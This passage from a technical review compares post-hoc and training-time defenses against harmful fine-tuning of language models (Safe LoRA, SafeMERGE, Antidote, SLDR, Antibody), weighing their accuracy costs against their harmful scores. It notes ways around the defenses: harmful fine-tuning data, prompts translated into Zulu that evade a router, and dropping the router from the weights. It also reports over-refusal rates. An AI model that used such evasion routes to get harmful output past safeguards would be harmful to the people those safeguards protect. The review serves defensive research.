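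A threshold that lowers attack success on one model can leave it unchanged on another. In *CSULoRA*, Marchenko Breneur, Danilov and colleagues (2026) found that $\tau = 0.35$ replaced very few layers in their models, so they used 0.5, the default in the published code. With that threshold, attack success on Gemma-3-4B fell from 48.9% to 4.0% with no loss on the instruction-following task, but attack success on Llama-3.2-3B stayed at about 60%.

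*Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning* tested several thresholds on Mistral-7B after training it on three harmless tasks in a row. The original model's attack success rate was 52.1%.

| Threshold $\tau$ | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success (%) | 77.5 | 72.9 | 77.5 | 50.4 |

Attack success was the same at thresholds of 0.1 and 0.5. At 1.0, where every layer qualifies for projection, it fell to about the original model's level. The study did not measure task accuracy after projection, so the drop at 1.0 may be another case of recovering the original model by removing what the adapter had learned.

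The same study applied $\tau = 0.5$ to Llama-3-8B and also measured over-refusal on OR-Bench-Hard, a set of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. Fine-tuning had raised attack success from 5.8% to 38.3% and lowered over-refusal from 72.4% to 11.1%. Safe LoRA brought attack success down to 20.3% and over-refusal up to 43.7%, both a little more than halfway back to the original model's rates. This suggests that the edit reversed fine-tuning in general, including its effect of making the model more willing to answer harmless questions.

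Projecting a fixed number of layers did not help much either. Projecting only the ten matrices with the lowest similarity, out of 128, still left Llama with an attack success rate of 36.5%. Projecting about a tenth of the layers, as in the original Llama-2 experiment, is therefore not a safe default.

### The Canadian re-test

The most informative test of how much Safe LoRA reduces accuracy on clean data comes from Vishnubhotla and colleagues at the National Research Council Canada, who did the work for the Canadian AI Safety Institute. They trained two Llama and two Qwen models on four harmless tasks with checkable answers: GSM8K; Science10k, which has science questions answered with written reasoning before the final choice; ARC, which has school science questions answered with a single letter; and BoolQ, which has true-or-false questions about a passage.

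For each model and task, they tried two adapter ranks and two choices of which layers to adapt, and saved a checkpoint after each of five passes over the data. This gave 20 checkpoints to choose from. They used Llama Guard to measure safety on 1,840 harmful prompts.

For ordinary LoRA, they chose the checkpoint with the highest accuracy. For Safe LoRA, they reported both the most accurate checkpoint and the one with the lowest harmful score. Each cell below gives accuracy, then harmful score, both in percent.

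| Task | Model | Before | LoRA | Safe LoRA: most accurate | Safe LoRA: safest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Llama-3.2-1B | 9.7 / 9.4 | 35.8 / 11.2 | 32.7 / 7.2 | 31.1 / 5.7 |
| GSM8K | Llama-3.1-8B | 45.9 / 5.1 | 68.5 / 6.9 | 67.8 / 3.2 | 49.7 / 2.5 |
| GSM8K | Qwen-3-4B | 57.7 / 27.0 | 72.8 / 8.5 | 79.1 / 6.9 | 78.1 / 6.6 |
| GSM8K | Qwen-3-8B | 44.4 / 6.8 | 76.8 / 7.0 | 81.6 / 5.9 | 71.0 / 5.1 |
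| Science10k | Llama-3.2-1B | 26.1 / 9.4 | 55.4 / 10.8 | 47.4 / 8.3 | 46.3 / 6.0 |
| Science10k | Llama-3.1-8B | 48.1 / 5.1 | 74.1 / 3.6 | 69.9 / 6.7 | 67.7 / 3.3 |
| Science10k | Qwen-3-4B | 29.5 / 27.0 | 75.3 / 14.2 | 76.8 / 8.3 | 76.8 / 8.3 |
| Science10k | Qwen-3-8B | 23.7 / 6.8 | 77.7 / 5.7 | 75.9 / 9.7 | 67.8 / 6.6 |
| ARC | Llama-3.2-1B | 19.3 / 9.4 | 68.6 / 10.7 | 67.6 / 4.8 | 63.5 / 3.1 |
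| ARC | Llama-3.1-8B | 76.4 / 5.1 | 85.6 / 6.5 | 85.6 / 5.2 | 82.8 / 1.8 |
| ARC | Qwen-3-4B | 78.2 / 27.0 | 86.9 / 48.7 | 85.9 / 5.8 | 84.8 / 4.5 |
| ARC | Qwen-3-8B | 86.4 / 6.8 | 91.0 / 35.8 | 91.8 / 18.6 | 91.5 / 18.3 |
| BoolQ | Llama-3.2-1B | 42.1 / 9.4 | 87.3 / 17.1 | 86.6 / 17.1 | 85.3 / 12.8 |
| BoolQ | Llama-3.1-8B | 72.0 / 5.1 | 90.8 / 7.8 | 90.7 / 10.0 | 90.4 / 7.1 |
| BoolQ | Qwen-3-4B | 87.2 / 27.0 | 90.1 / 5.2 | 89.9 / 5.2 | 88.0 / 4.5 |
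| BoolQ | Qwen-3-8B | 87.3 / 6.8 | 91.3 / 7.1 | 90.9 / 8.2 | 90.3 / 6.5 |

Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K shows how much the rule for choosing a checkpoint matters. Using the unrounded figures, the share of the fine-tuning gain lost is

$$\frac{68.46 - 67.78}{68.46 - 45.94} \approx 3\% \qquad\text{or}\qquad \frac{68.46 - 49.73}{68.46 - 45.94} \approx 83\%$$

With the same model and task, the defense lowers accuracy by 0.7 points at the most accurate checkpoint and by 18.7 points at the safest. The standard error of a difference is about 1.8 points with 1,319 test problems, so the 0.7-point loss could be noise, but the 18.7-point loss is far outside the margin of error.

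Choosing the safest checkpoint lowered the harmful score only from 3.2 to 2.5, or about 13 fewer unsafe answers to 1,840 prompts, and it lowered accuracy by 18 points. Few providers would want that trade, but researchers who selected checkpoints only for safety would report the larger accuracy loss. Taking the accuracy figure from one checkpoint and the safety figure from the other would make Safe LoRA look better than it is.

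Across all 16 combinations of model and task, accuracy fell by an average of 0.5 points for the most accurate checkpoints and 3.9 points for the safest. Among the most accurate checkpoints, the Llama models lost 2.2 points on average, while the Qwen models gained 1.3.

Science10k caused the most consistent losses. Llama-3.2-1B lost 8.0 points with the most accurate checkpoint and 9.1 with the safest, or 27% and 31% of the gain. Llama-3.1-8B lost 4.1 and 6.3 points, or 16% and 24% of the gain. No Safe LoRA checkpoint came close to the accuracy of ordinary LoRA, so choosing the most accurate one does not avoid the loss.

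The results were even worse for Qwen-3-8B on Science10k, where Safe LoRA reduced both accuracy and safety. The safest Safe LoRA checkpoint was 9.9 points less accurate than ordinary LoRA and had a slightly higher harmful score. With the most accurate checkpoint, accuracy was 1.8 points lower and the harmful score rose from 5.7 to 9.7.

By contrast, Qwen-3-4B improved on both measures on GSM8K, with accuracy rising from 72.8% to 79.1% and the harmful score falling from 8.5 to 6.9. The accuracy gain is nearly four standard errors, so the choice of test problems probably doesn't explain it. Ordinary fine-tuning may have changed this model too much, in which case shrinking part of the update would also improve its accuracy. A lower learning rate might have had the same effect without a defense.

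The safety comparison has two limitations. Vishnubhotla and colleagues did not report the safest checkpoint of ordinary LoRA, so some of the apparent benefit in the last column may come from selecting a checkpoint for safety rather than from the projection. Fine-tuning also made the models only slightly more harmful on the tasks with written answers. On GSM8K, for example, it raised the harmful score of Llama-3.1-8B only from 5.1 to 6.9. The study measures the accuracy loss well for customers with harmless data, but it doesn't show how much Safe LoRA lowers accuracy when it has to counteract harmful examples.

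### Why the ARC safety gains are misleading

The largest safety gains in the table are for the Qwen models on ARC. Safe LoRA seems to reduce Qwen-3-4B's harmful score from 48.7 to 5.8 while losing only 1 point of accuracy. But the score of 48.7 without the defense does not mean the model gave harmful advice to almost half the prompts.

Many of the answers that Llama Guard marked as unsafe were useless one-letter or one-word replies, which training on ARC and BoolQ can produce. In one example, a user who claimed to have killed a friend asked how to destroy the evidence. A model trained on BoolQ answered "FALSE", and Llama Guard marked this as unsafe although it gave the user no help. Vishnubhotla and colleagues suggest that such exchanges differ too much from the classifier's training data for its judgments to be reliable.

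Safe LoRA made many of these answers coherent again, so Llama Guard could recognize them as safe. This benefits the customer, because a model that answers in sentences is more useful outside the task. But the drop from 48.7 to 5.8 mostly reflects the recovery of normal writing, so it does not represent 43 points of protection gained for 1 point of accuracy.

Besides checking perplexity, the researchers suggest rewriting harmful prompts in the format of the fine-tuning task. For a model trained on ARC, a prompt would become a multiple-choice question with a harmful option. This test is closer to how people would use the model, and the model could fail it even if it refuses ordinary harmful requests.

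### Losing the task on heavily contaminated data

*Beyond Average Safety* tested Safe LoRA on data that were half harmful, with three training runs for each result. These are the results for GSM8K, where the starting model is the one after ordinary safety training:

| Model | Accuracy: start (%) | Accuracy: undefended (%) | Accuracy: Safe LoRA (%) | Harmful score: start | Harmful score: undefended | Harmful score: Safe LoRA |
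|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 17.0 | 63.3 | 13.5 | 35.0 | 63.7 | 35.8 |
| Qwen-3.5-9B | 25.0 | 30.0 | 25.8 | 54.6 | 68.1 | 50.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17.5 | 35.5 | 17.3 | 78.6 | 89.4 | 77.8 |

Safe LoRA returned all three models to roughly their starting accuracy and harmful score. Qwen-3.5-4B lost 49.8 points of accuracy, or 108% of what it had gained from fine-tuning. The accuracy figures come from only 200 problems, but that loss is too large to be sampling noise. The harmful scores are therefore low because Safe LoRA undid the fine-tuning, including the accuracy gain the customer wanted.

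The classification results look much better for Qwen-3.5-4B, partly because fine-tuning added little accuracy to begin with. On SST-2, the model went from 94.0% to 97.3% without a defense, but reached 95.2% with Safe LoRA. That 2.1-point loss is 64% of the gain, although a gain of 3.3 points is too small to measure precisely on 200 sentences. Llama-3.1-8B went from 83.0% to 99.5% without a defense, but reached only 87.8% with Safe LoRA, losing 71% of the gain.

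With Safe LoRA, Qwen-3.5-4B's harmful score on SST-2 stayed between 35.1 and 36.4 at harmful ratios from 5% to 50%, and its accuracy between 95.2% and 95.7%. Robust protection could produce such stable results, but so could losing most of the update, because the model would then score about the same whatever was in the training data.

A provider can test whether the projection is more selective than simpler edits by comparing it with deleting the updates in the same layers and with multiplying the whole adapter by a number below 1. If either edit gives the same accuracy at the same harmful score, the alignment matrix adds nothing, and the provider can use the simpler edit.

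## Merging, pruning and patching after fine-tuning

Safe LoRA removes part of a suspect layer's update without replacing it. Other post-hoc defenses mix the update with one from a safer model, shrink parts of it, set individual weights to zero, or add a separate safety adapter. Each of these operations can destroy something the model learned from the user's data.

### SafeMERGE: mixing suspect layers with a safe adapter

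Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues (2025), in *SafeMERGE*, find suspect layers with Safe LoRA's cosine test but repair them differently. They train a second adapter on the same chat model, using only harmful prompts with safe answers. A provider can train this adapter once and reuse it for every customer. If a layer's similarity is below the threshold $\tau$, SafeMERGE replaces its update with

$$\Delta W_{\text{merged}} = \alpha\,\Delta W_{\text{task}} + (1-\alpha)\,\Delta W_{\text{safe}}$$

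With $\alpha = 0.8$, a merged layer keeps 80% of its task update and gains 20% of the safety update. Accuracy can fall because the task update is weaker or because the safety update interferes with the task.

The researchers fine-tuned four chat models on GSM8K and on PubMedQA, a set of medical research questions. Neither dataset contained harmful examples. They tried thresholds from 0.1 to 1.0 for Safe LoRA. SafeMERGE worked best with thresholds of about 0.65 to 0.75 and $\alpha$ between 0.6 and 0.9. With these settings, it merged a little under half of the adapted layers in the Llama models and 34 of 56 in the Qwen models. Each cell gives accuracy, then the harmful score on DirectHarm4, both in percent.

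| Task | Model | Before | Plain fine-tuning | Safe LoRA | SafeMERGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Llama-2-7B | 22.7 / 5.0 | 27.4 / 27.8 | 26.2 / 10.2 | 27.0 / 7.5 |
| GSM8K | Llama-3.1-8B | 73.8 / 11.3 | 78.2 / 28.3 | 77.9 / 15.1 | 78.5 / 8.8 |
| GSM8K | Qwen-2-7B | 58.4 / 18.2 | 70.1 / 25.3 | 74.4 / 22.3 | 72.9 / 8.2 |
| GSM8K | Qwen-2.5-7B | 54.6 / 14.2 | 77.0 / 22.1 | 78.1 / 19.4 | 78.4 / 10.1 |
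| PubMedQA | Llama-2-7B | 55.2 / 5.0 | 72.6 / 12.5 | 71.4 / 10.7 | 72.2 / 8.1 |
| PubMedQA | Llama-3.1-8B | 74.4 / 11.3 | 78.8 / 23.5 | 78.3 / 16.7 | 79.0 / 9.1 |
| PubMedQA | Qwen-2-7B | 73.6 / 18.2 | 79.6 / 26.0 | 82.8 / 19.5 | 80.3 / 8.5 |
| PubMedQA | Qwen-2.5-7B | 73.2 / 14.2 | 78.8 / 20.2 | 79.1 / 17.1 | 79.5 / 11.1 |

Averaged over the eight rows, Safe LoRA and SafeMERGE both have task accuracy about 0.7 points higher than plain fine-tuning, mostly because of Qwen-2-7B. SafeMERGE reduces the average harmful score more, from 23.2 to 8.9, while Safe LoRA reduces it to 16.4.

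Safe LoRA did lose accuracy on three telecommunications datasets. Plain fine-tuning added an average of 17 points there, of which Safe LoRA lost 1.8 (about 10%) and SafeMERGE lost 0.2 (about 1%). SafeMERGE was also safer, with an average harmful score of 9.5 compared with 14.6. However, both methods used thresholds that had worked well for SafeMERGE on the earlier tasks, and Safe LoRA might have done better with thresholds chosen for it.

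Merging the wrong layers can do much more damage. When Djuhera and colleagues selected layers by Euclidean distance instead of cosine similarity, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on GSM8K fell to 42.1%, far below the 73.8% it had before fine-tuning, so the merge damaged old abilities as well as the new skill. The merging rule also affects accuracy. TIES, which drops small changes and resolves conflicts between positive and negative ones, returned Llama-2-7B to exactly its original 55.2% on PubMedQA.

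An older method, RESTA, edits every layer. The provider trains an adapter on harmful answers and subtracts a fraction of it from the fine-tuned model. This also subtracts anything the harmful adapter has in common with the task. In the SafeMERGE experiments, RESTA eliminated 92% of Qwen-2.5-7B's gain on GSM8K and still left a harmful score of 18.3. Marchenko Breneur and colleagues found that RESTA left two models 7 and 13 points worse at following instructions than before fine-tuning.

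### CSULoRA: shrinking suspect components

Marchenko Breneur and colleagues designed CSULoRA to avoid the hard choice between keeping an update and projecting it. From Safe LoRA's alignment matrix, the method finds the main directions for a layer's inputs and outputs. It then splits the finished update $\Delta W_0$ into four blocks, according to whether each side lies within those directions. The corrected update solves

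$$\min_{\Delta W}\; \tfrac{1}{2}\|\Delta W - \Delta W_0\|^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{b}\lambda_b\,\|\Delta W_b\|^2$$

where the sum covers the three blocks that lie partly or wholly outside the alignment directions. The first term penalizes any change to the adapter, and the second penalizes whatever remains in the suspect blocks. Setting the gradient to zero gives a simple answer for each suspect block:

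$$\Delta W_b = \frac{\Delta W_{0,b}}{1+\lambda_b}, \qquad \lambda_b = \frac{E_b}{E_{\text{aligned}} + 0.05\,E_{\text{total}}}$$

Here $E$ is the sum of a block's squared entries. If the fully aligned block has 40% of the total and a suspect block has 20%, then $\lambda_b = 0.2/0.45 = 0.44$ and the suspect block keeps 69% of its size. If the shares are 5% and 65%, it keeps 13%. Since $\lambda_b$ can't exceed 20, every block keeps at least 1/21 of its size. The last step then compresses the result to the adapter's original rank, which may discard a little more.

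A harmless skill outside the alignment directions shrinks as much as a harmful one. The test used 20,000 instruction-following examples, 5% of them harmful. Accuracy is the average of four IFEval scores.

| Model | Llama-3.2-3B: accuracy (%) | Llama-3.2-3B: attack success (%) | Gemma-3-4B: accuracy (%) | Gemma-3-4B: attack success (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 73.6 | 2.7 | 76.5 | 2.5 |
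| Undefended baseline | 83.0 | 60.6 | 84.4 | 48.9 |
| Safe LoRA | 80.9 | 62.1 | 85.1 | 4.0 |
| CSULoRA | 79.2 | 1.7 | 85.8 | 1.4 |

On Llama, CSULoRA lost 3.8 points, or 40% of the gain, and Safe LoRA lost 2.1 points, or 22%. But Safe LoRA gave this model no protection, so the two losses are not comparable. A fair test would raise Safe LoRA's threshold until it was equally safe, but the researchers report no results above the default of 0.5. On Gemma, both methods worked and CSULoRA was 0.7 points more accurate, but with a single run that difference could easily be chance. CSULoRA therefore restored safety more reliably, but there is no good evidence that shrinking components reduces accuracy less than projecting them.

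### Antidote: pruning weights

Huang, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2024), in *Antidote*, set individual weights to zero. They borrow a score from Wanda, a method for compressing models. For a weight $w_j$ that multiplies the input $x_j$, the score is

$$|w_j| \cdot \|x_j\|$$

averaged over a set of examples. Wanda deletes the weights with the lowest scores because the model hardly uses them. Antidote computes the scores on 2,000 harmful questions with harmful answers and deletes the weights with the highest.

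The weights Antidote prunes may be just as important for harmless text, and then pruning them also damages the user's task. Huang and colleagues provide some evidence of this. When they computed the importance scores on the user's harmless examples instead, the harmful score was only 1.1 points higher on average. Most of Antidote's protection therefore doesn't depend on finding weights specific to harmful answers.

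The share of weights that Antidote prunes is its defense strength. These results are for Llama-2-7B on SST-2 with 20% harmful data:

| Share pruned | 0% | 1% | 5% | 10% | 15% | 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful score | 79.4 | 73.6 | 68.7 | 64.6 | 58.9 | 57.0 |
| Accuracy (%) | 95.2 | 95.0 | 94.5 | 93.4 | 91.1 | 80.1 |
| Accuracy cost (points) | – | 0.2 | 0.7 | 1.8 | 4.1 | 15.1 |

Going from 15% to 25% lowers the harmful score by another 1.9 points and accuracy by another 11 points. The paper gives 20% as the default, but its main results match the 10% column. A developer who uses that default may lose more accuracy than the main results suggest.

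When Huang and colleagues pruned only 5% of the weights, accuracy on the math problems in GSM8K fell from 21.9% to 16.1%. That 5.8-point loss is at least 26% of the gain from fine-tuning and, with 1,000 problems, more than three standard errors. On AGNews, accuracy fell from 92.7% to 88.0%. The paper's text understates the average loss on GSM8K across five learning rates. It gives 0.38 points, but the averages in the paper's table, 17.3% and 13.9%, differ by 3.5 points.

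Antidote also lost accuracy on a newer model. In *SLDR*, Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) ran it on Llama-3.1-8B, using SST-2 data mixed with harmful data at five ratios. The average harmful score fell from 11.5 to 1.5, its level before fine-tuning, but accuracy fell from 92.4% to 84.9%, which erased about 35% of the accuracy gained from fine-tuning.

*Panacea* (2025) reports that adding purely random noise to the weights can also undo harmful behavior, but makes the model worse at the user's task. Harmful fine-tuning seems easy to disrupt, so the difficulty is in preserving task accuracy. Panacea optimizes the noise to do this. In the Llama-3.1-8B experiments by Zhang and colleagues, Panacea reduced task accuracy by 3.1 points and lowered the average harmful score to 5.2. It preserved more accuracy than Antidote but gave less protection.

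### A safety adapter that leaves existing weights alone

A patch can also add safety without removing anything. Mou, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace*, trained a LoRA adapter on safe answers to 4,000 jailbreak prompts, which are worded to get around a model's refusals. The adapter's update was nearly orthogonal to the main directions of the model's existing weights, so it should interfere little with what those weights already do.

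As with AsFT, near-orthogonality alone is weak evidence for the explanation, because random directions are also nearly orthogonal. But adapters trained on code and finance were less orthogonal and reduced general ability more, which gives the explanation some support.

The baseline below is full fine-tuning on the same safety data. WildJailbreak measures attack success, and MATH-500 is a set of competition mathematics problems.

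| Model | Version | WildJailbreak (%) | MMLU (%) | MATH-500 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Original | 40.1 | 70.4 | 71.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Full fine-tuning | 0.1 | 67.2 | 60.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Safety adapter | 7.8 | 69.5 | 70.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Original | 18.3 | 54.5 | 45.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Full fine-tuning | 0.1 | 9.3 | 32.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Safety adapter | 0.5 | 53.5 | 45.6 |

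The adapter lowered these two models' scores by about a point on MMLU and at most a point on MATH-500. Mistral-7B lost 3.5 points on MMLU. Full fine-tuning was far more damaging, partly because the models began to refuse harmless requests.

These are losses of general ability in chat models that no user had fine-tuned. Mou and colleagues did not add the adapter to a model just fine-tuned on a customer's task, where it would also have to avoid interfering with the task update, which was not part of the adapter's training.

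### SLDR: a patch that switches on for harmful requests

Zhang and colleagues train their safety adapter after the user's fine-tuning and use it only when a request looks harmful. Their method, SLDR, works as follows:

1. Before fine-tuning, scale the weights of one layer at a time up and down by 10% and 20%, and count how many harmless but dangerous-sounding prompts the model refuses.
2. Pick the layer where scaling up increases refusals most and the layer where it reduces them most.
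3. After the user's fine-tuning, train a LoRA adapter on those two layers with 100 harmful prompts and safe answers.
4. For each new request, compare the model's internal state at the last word with its states for known harmful and harmless prompts.
5. Use the adapter if the request is closer to the harmful ones. Otherwise, answer with the fine-tuned model as it is.

On SST-2 with Llama-3.1-8B, SLDR lowered the average harmful score from 11.5 to 0.1 and accuracy from 92.39% to 92.32%. On AGNews, GSM8K and a coding test, accuracy was identical to the undefended model's, at 83.0%, 72.1% and 59.8%.

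The routing in steps 4 and 5 explains these matching scores, because the unmodified fine-tuned model answers any test question that doesn't trigger the adapter. When the researchers left the adapter on for every request, accuracy fell from 93.0% to 91.4% on SST-2 and from 84.3% to 72.7% on AGNews, so a patch on just two layers can undo a good deal of task learning. The choice of layers made little difference to the harmful score. Training all the other layers instead gave scores of 0.9 on Qwen2.5 and 0.2 on Mistral, compared with 0.2 and 0.1 for the chosen pair.

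The router's error rate therefore matters most. It made no errors when separating news items from openly harmful requests, but these are easy to tell apart. A security company's prompts could look much more like attacks. Disguised requests are also a weakness. Harmful prompts translated into Zulu got unsafe answers 61.5% of the time with the defense and 66.8% without it. The router adds only about 0.02 seconds per request, but it has to run alongside the model, and anyone who holds the weights can leave it out.

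### Choosing the strength on separate data

With most of these defenses, a provider can try many settings on one finished model. Once the safe adapter exists, SafeMERGE needs no further training and can run without a GPU. Antidote's pruning took about two and a half minutes. The provider can change SLDR's routing threshold at any time, although SLDR's adapter needs a short training run for each customer. Testing each version on the user's task and on harmful prompts accounts for most of the expense.

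Trying many settings makes it easy to pick one that scored well by luck. If ten settings had the same true accuracy and independent errors, the best measured score would be about 1.5 standard errors too high on average. The bias is smaller when every setting starts from the same adapter, because the edited models tend to miss the same questions. But many of the reported accuracy losses are smaller than one standard error.

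Djuhera and colleagues acknowledge that they tuned SafeMERGE on the test sets, and say this is standard practice for the rival methods too. As a check, they tuned it for Llama-3.1-8B on a fifth of the GSM8K data and tested it on the rest. The best threshold was about 0.7, close to the 0.75 they had chosen before, and they report that the scores were consistent with their main results. The check is reassuring, but it covers only one model and one task.

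A provider should set aside some of the user's examples and some harmful prompts for choosing the strength of the defense. Accuracy generally falls as these defenses get stronger, so a sensible rule is to choose the weakest setting that meets the limit on harmful answers. The provider can then test only that setting and the undefended model on data not used to make the choice.

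## Combined defenses and comparisons in a single setup

A provider can combine several defenses, for example by hardening the safety training and then restricting the user's fine-tuning. If each defense lowers accuracy independently, the losses should add up. The total could be larger if the defenses interfere with each other, or smaller if they restrict the same changes.

### Vaccine with EWC

Huang and colleagues hardened Llama-2-7B with Vaccine and then used EWC, which penalizes changes to important weights, during fine-tuning on contaminated data. They tried three penalty strengths, with the two stronger ones a thousand and a million times the weakest.

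| EWC penalty $\lambda$ | SST-2: harmful score | SST-2: accuracy (%) | AGNews: harmful score | AGNews: accuracy (%) | GSM8K: harmful score | GSM8K: accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 43.8 | 17.6 | 43.8 | 28.8 | 43.8 | 2.2 |
| None (Vaccine alone) | 48.2 | 93.8 | 47.8 | 89.2 | 69.4 | 20.2 |
| $10^6$ | 48.8 | 93.6 | 48.0 | 89.0 | 69.8 | 21.2 |
| $10^9$ | 44.6 | 92.2 | 44.8 | 88.0 | 70.0 | 19.4 |
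| $10^{12}$ | 43.0 | 54.4 | 43.2 | 58.6 | 42.8 | 6.2 |

The weakest EWC penalty had almost no effect. On SST-2, the middle one lowered the harmful score by 3.6 points and accuracy by 1.6, which is a reasonable trade. The strongest lowered accuracy by another 37.8 points but the harmful score by only another 1.6. By then the model was about as unsafe as before fine-tuning, so EWC had no further damage to prevent.

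On GSM8K, the middle penalty gave no protection, and the strongest, a thousand times larger, eliminated 78% of the accuracy gain. A useful setting may lie between them, but nobody has reported testing any value in that range.

The accuracy losses from Vaccine and EWC were not additive on SST-2. With 10% harmful data, Vaccine alone lost 0.6 points and EWC alone lost 7.6, but the two combined lost only 2.2 with the same EWC penalty. The reason is unclear, but the combined version may have used two adapters, while EWC alone used one for both safety training and the user's task.

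### Booster with Vaccine or Lisa

Huang and colleagues also combined Vaccine with Booster, which makes harmful data less effective at changing the model. They used 500 refusals for safety training instead of their usual 5,000, and fine-tuned on SST-2 datasets of five sizes. On average, adding Vaccine to Booster lowered the harmful score from 45.1 to 41.2 and accuracy from 94.1% to 93.4%. Both fell at every dataset size, so the small accuracy loss is probably real.

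Akram and colleagues later tested a similar hybrid. Before the attack, the hybrid, Booster and Vaccine models all refused every harmful prompt, so a provider has to simulate an attack to choose among them.

There is more evidence on combining Booster with Lisa, which alternates between safety data and user data during fine-tuning. Huang and colleagues tested the pair on GSM8K with 10% harmful data, and *Antibody* repeated the test with 20%. The table compares the measured accuracy with what it would be if the two defenses' separate effects added up.

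| Experiment | Model | Undefended (%) | Lisa (%) | Booster (%) | Both, if effects add (%) | Both, measured (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | Llama-2-7B | 16.1 | 11.8 | 18.1 | 13.8 | 13.6 |
| Huang and colleagues | Gemma-2-9B | 59.5 | 54.5 | 58.4 | 53.4 | 61.1 |
| Huang and colleagues | Qwen-2-7B | 66.8 | 61.6 | 70.0 | 64.8 | 69.1 |
| *Antibody* | Llama-2-7B | 10.9 | 9.2 | 16.3 | 14.6 | 12.2 |
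| *Antibody* | Gemma-2-9B | 56.7 | 55.0 | 59.0 | 57.2 | 57.3 |
| *Antibody* | Qwen-2-7B | 64.7 | 63.9 | 68.6 | 67.9 | 69.1 |

Each comparison between the last two columns involves four measurements, so its standard error is two to three points. Only Gemma's 7.7-point difference in the first experiment is clearly larger than that, and it did not recur in the second. Adding the two defenses' separate effects therefore gives a reasonable first estimate of their combined effect, and there is no sign that they interfere badly with each other.

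The combination was also much safer, with a harmful score between 1.0 and 2.0 in all six cases, compared with 14.5 to 37.9 for the undefended models. It was more accurate than the undefended model in five of the six cases, mostly because Booster's gains offset Lisa's losses. If Booster's gains are not real, stacking the two defenses might reduce accuracy.

### How Antibody works

*Antibody*, presented at the ICLR 2026 machine learning conference, is a single method with parts designed to work together at two stages. During safety training, it tries to make the loss on harmful answers flat around the model's weights. If $h(\theta)$ is that loss, the method penalizes

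$$h(\theta) - \min_{\|\phi-\theta\|\le\rho} h(\phi)$$

which is the most that an attacker could lower the loss by moving the weights a distance of at most $\rho$. In a flat region, harmful examples produce small gradients, so they change the model slowly.

Antibody estimates the minimum with one step along the harmful gradient, which gives the same penalty as Booster. Unlike Booster, Antibody adjusts the penalty's strength at every step and sets it to zero when ordinary safety training is already flattening the loss enough.

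During fine-tuning, Antibody gives each of the user's examples a weight. For a prompt $x_i$ with answer $y_i$, it compares the probability $\pi$ that the model assigns to that answer with the probability of a generic refusal:

$$r_i = \log\frac{\pi(y_i \mid x_i)}{\pi(y_{\text{refusal}} \mid x_i)}, \qquad w_i = \frac{\exp(r_i/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp(r_j/\tau)}$$

The sum covers all the examples in the batch. The temperature $\tau$, set to 1 in the experiments, controls how unequal the weights are. Suppose a batch has three harmless examples whose answers are 9, 6 and 4 times as likely as a refusal, and a harmful one whose answer is as likely as a refusal. Their weights are 0.45, 0.30, 0.20 and 0.05, whereas ordinary training would give each example 0.25.

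The harmful example now has little influence, but the third harmless example also has less than half the weight of the first. A model trained with Antibody may therefore learn less from harmless examples that are difficult for it, which are often the ones it could learn the most from.

The weights work only while the model still considers refusal likely on harmful prompts. Antibody's safety training therefore has another term, which teaches the model to give generic refusals even after a simulated step of harmful training. The ablation on GSM8K, with 20% harmful data, adds one component at a time:

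| Components | Harmful score | GSM8K accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended baseline | 23.9 | 10.9 |
| Flattening | 13.0 | 16.0 |
| Flattening and weighting | 4.4 | 13.8 |
| Flattening, weighting and refusals after a simulated step | 1.2 | 15.1 |

Flattening accounts for all of the accuracy gain. Weighting then lowers the harmful score by 8.6 points and accuracy by 2.2, and the refusal term recovers 1.2 points of accuracy. With 1,000 test problems, the standard error of these differences is about 1.5 points, so the gain from flattening is reliable, but the later changes in accuracy are uncertain.

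Antibody also takes more computation. Safety training took 5.8 hours instead of 1.0, but the provider does this only once. Each fine-tuning job took 0.46 hours instead of 0.26. The paper calls this overhead minimal, although it makes every job 77% longer. The protection also fails at high learning rates. The harmful score rises sharply at $10^{-4}$, ten times the rate in the main experiments.

### Five models on four tasks

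*Antibody* compares the defenses on Llama-2-7B with 20% harmful data, using the same safety tests for all. Each cell gives accuracy, then harmful score, both in percent.

| Defense | SST-2 | AGNews | GSM8K | AlpacaEval | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended baseline | 92.7 / 36.3 | 85.4 / 34.6 | 10.9 / 23.9 | 61.4 / 39.5 | 62.6 / 33.6 |
| Vaccine | 91.7 / 44.2 | 82.4 / 39.7 | 11.7 / 23.6 | 54.3 / 55.9 | 60.0 / 40.9 |
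| Lisa | 92.5 / 22.9 | 84.5 / 20.9 | 9.2 / 5.9 | 57.6 / 11.4 | 61.0 / 15.3 |
| Booster | 92.6 / 14.3 | 86.7 / 15.9 | 16.3 / 9.1 | 65.2 / 36.9 | 65.2 / 19.0 |
| Antibody | 93.6 / 1.5 | 87.3 / 1.2 | 15.1 / 1.2 | 58.1 / 24.2 | 63.5 / 7.0 |

On average, Antibody is the safest defense and is 0.9 points more accurate than the undefended model. That average combines a mean gain of 2.3 points on the three tasks with right answers and a loss of 3.3 on AlpacaEval. Antibody's harmful score on AlpacaEval is 24.2, while Lisa's is 11.4 with nearly the same win rate. On these figures, Lisa would be the better choice for a provider whose customers want a general assistant.

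The AlpacaEval results come from one run on 105 prompts. The standard error of a difference is almost 7 points, so neither Antibody's loss nor Booster's 3.8-point gain is distinguishable from zero. The harmful scores are more reliable because they use 699 prompts. Open-ended instructions may resemble harmful requests more than film reviews do, which would make it harder for the weights to separate these instructions from harmful requests.

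Combining Booster and Lisa does nearly as well as Antibody. Averaged over SST-2, AGNews and GSM8K, Antibody is 2.7 points more accurate than the combination on Llama-2-7B, with similar safety. On Qwen-2-7B, the two are equally accurate. On Gemma-2-9B, Antibody is 0.5 points more accurate but has a higher harmful score (4.7 compared with 2.7).

### Why some defenses beat the undefended baseline

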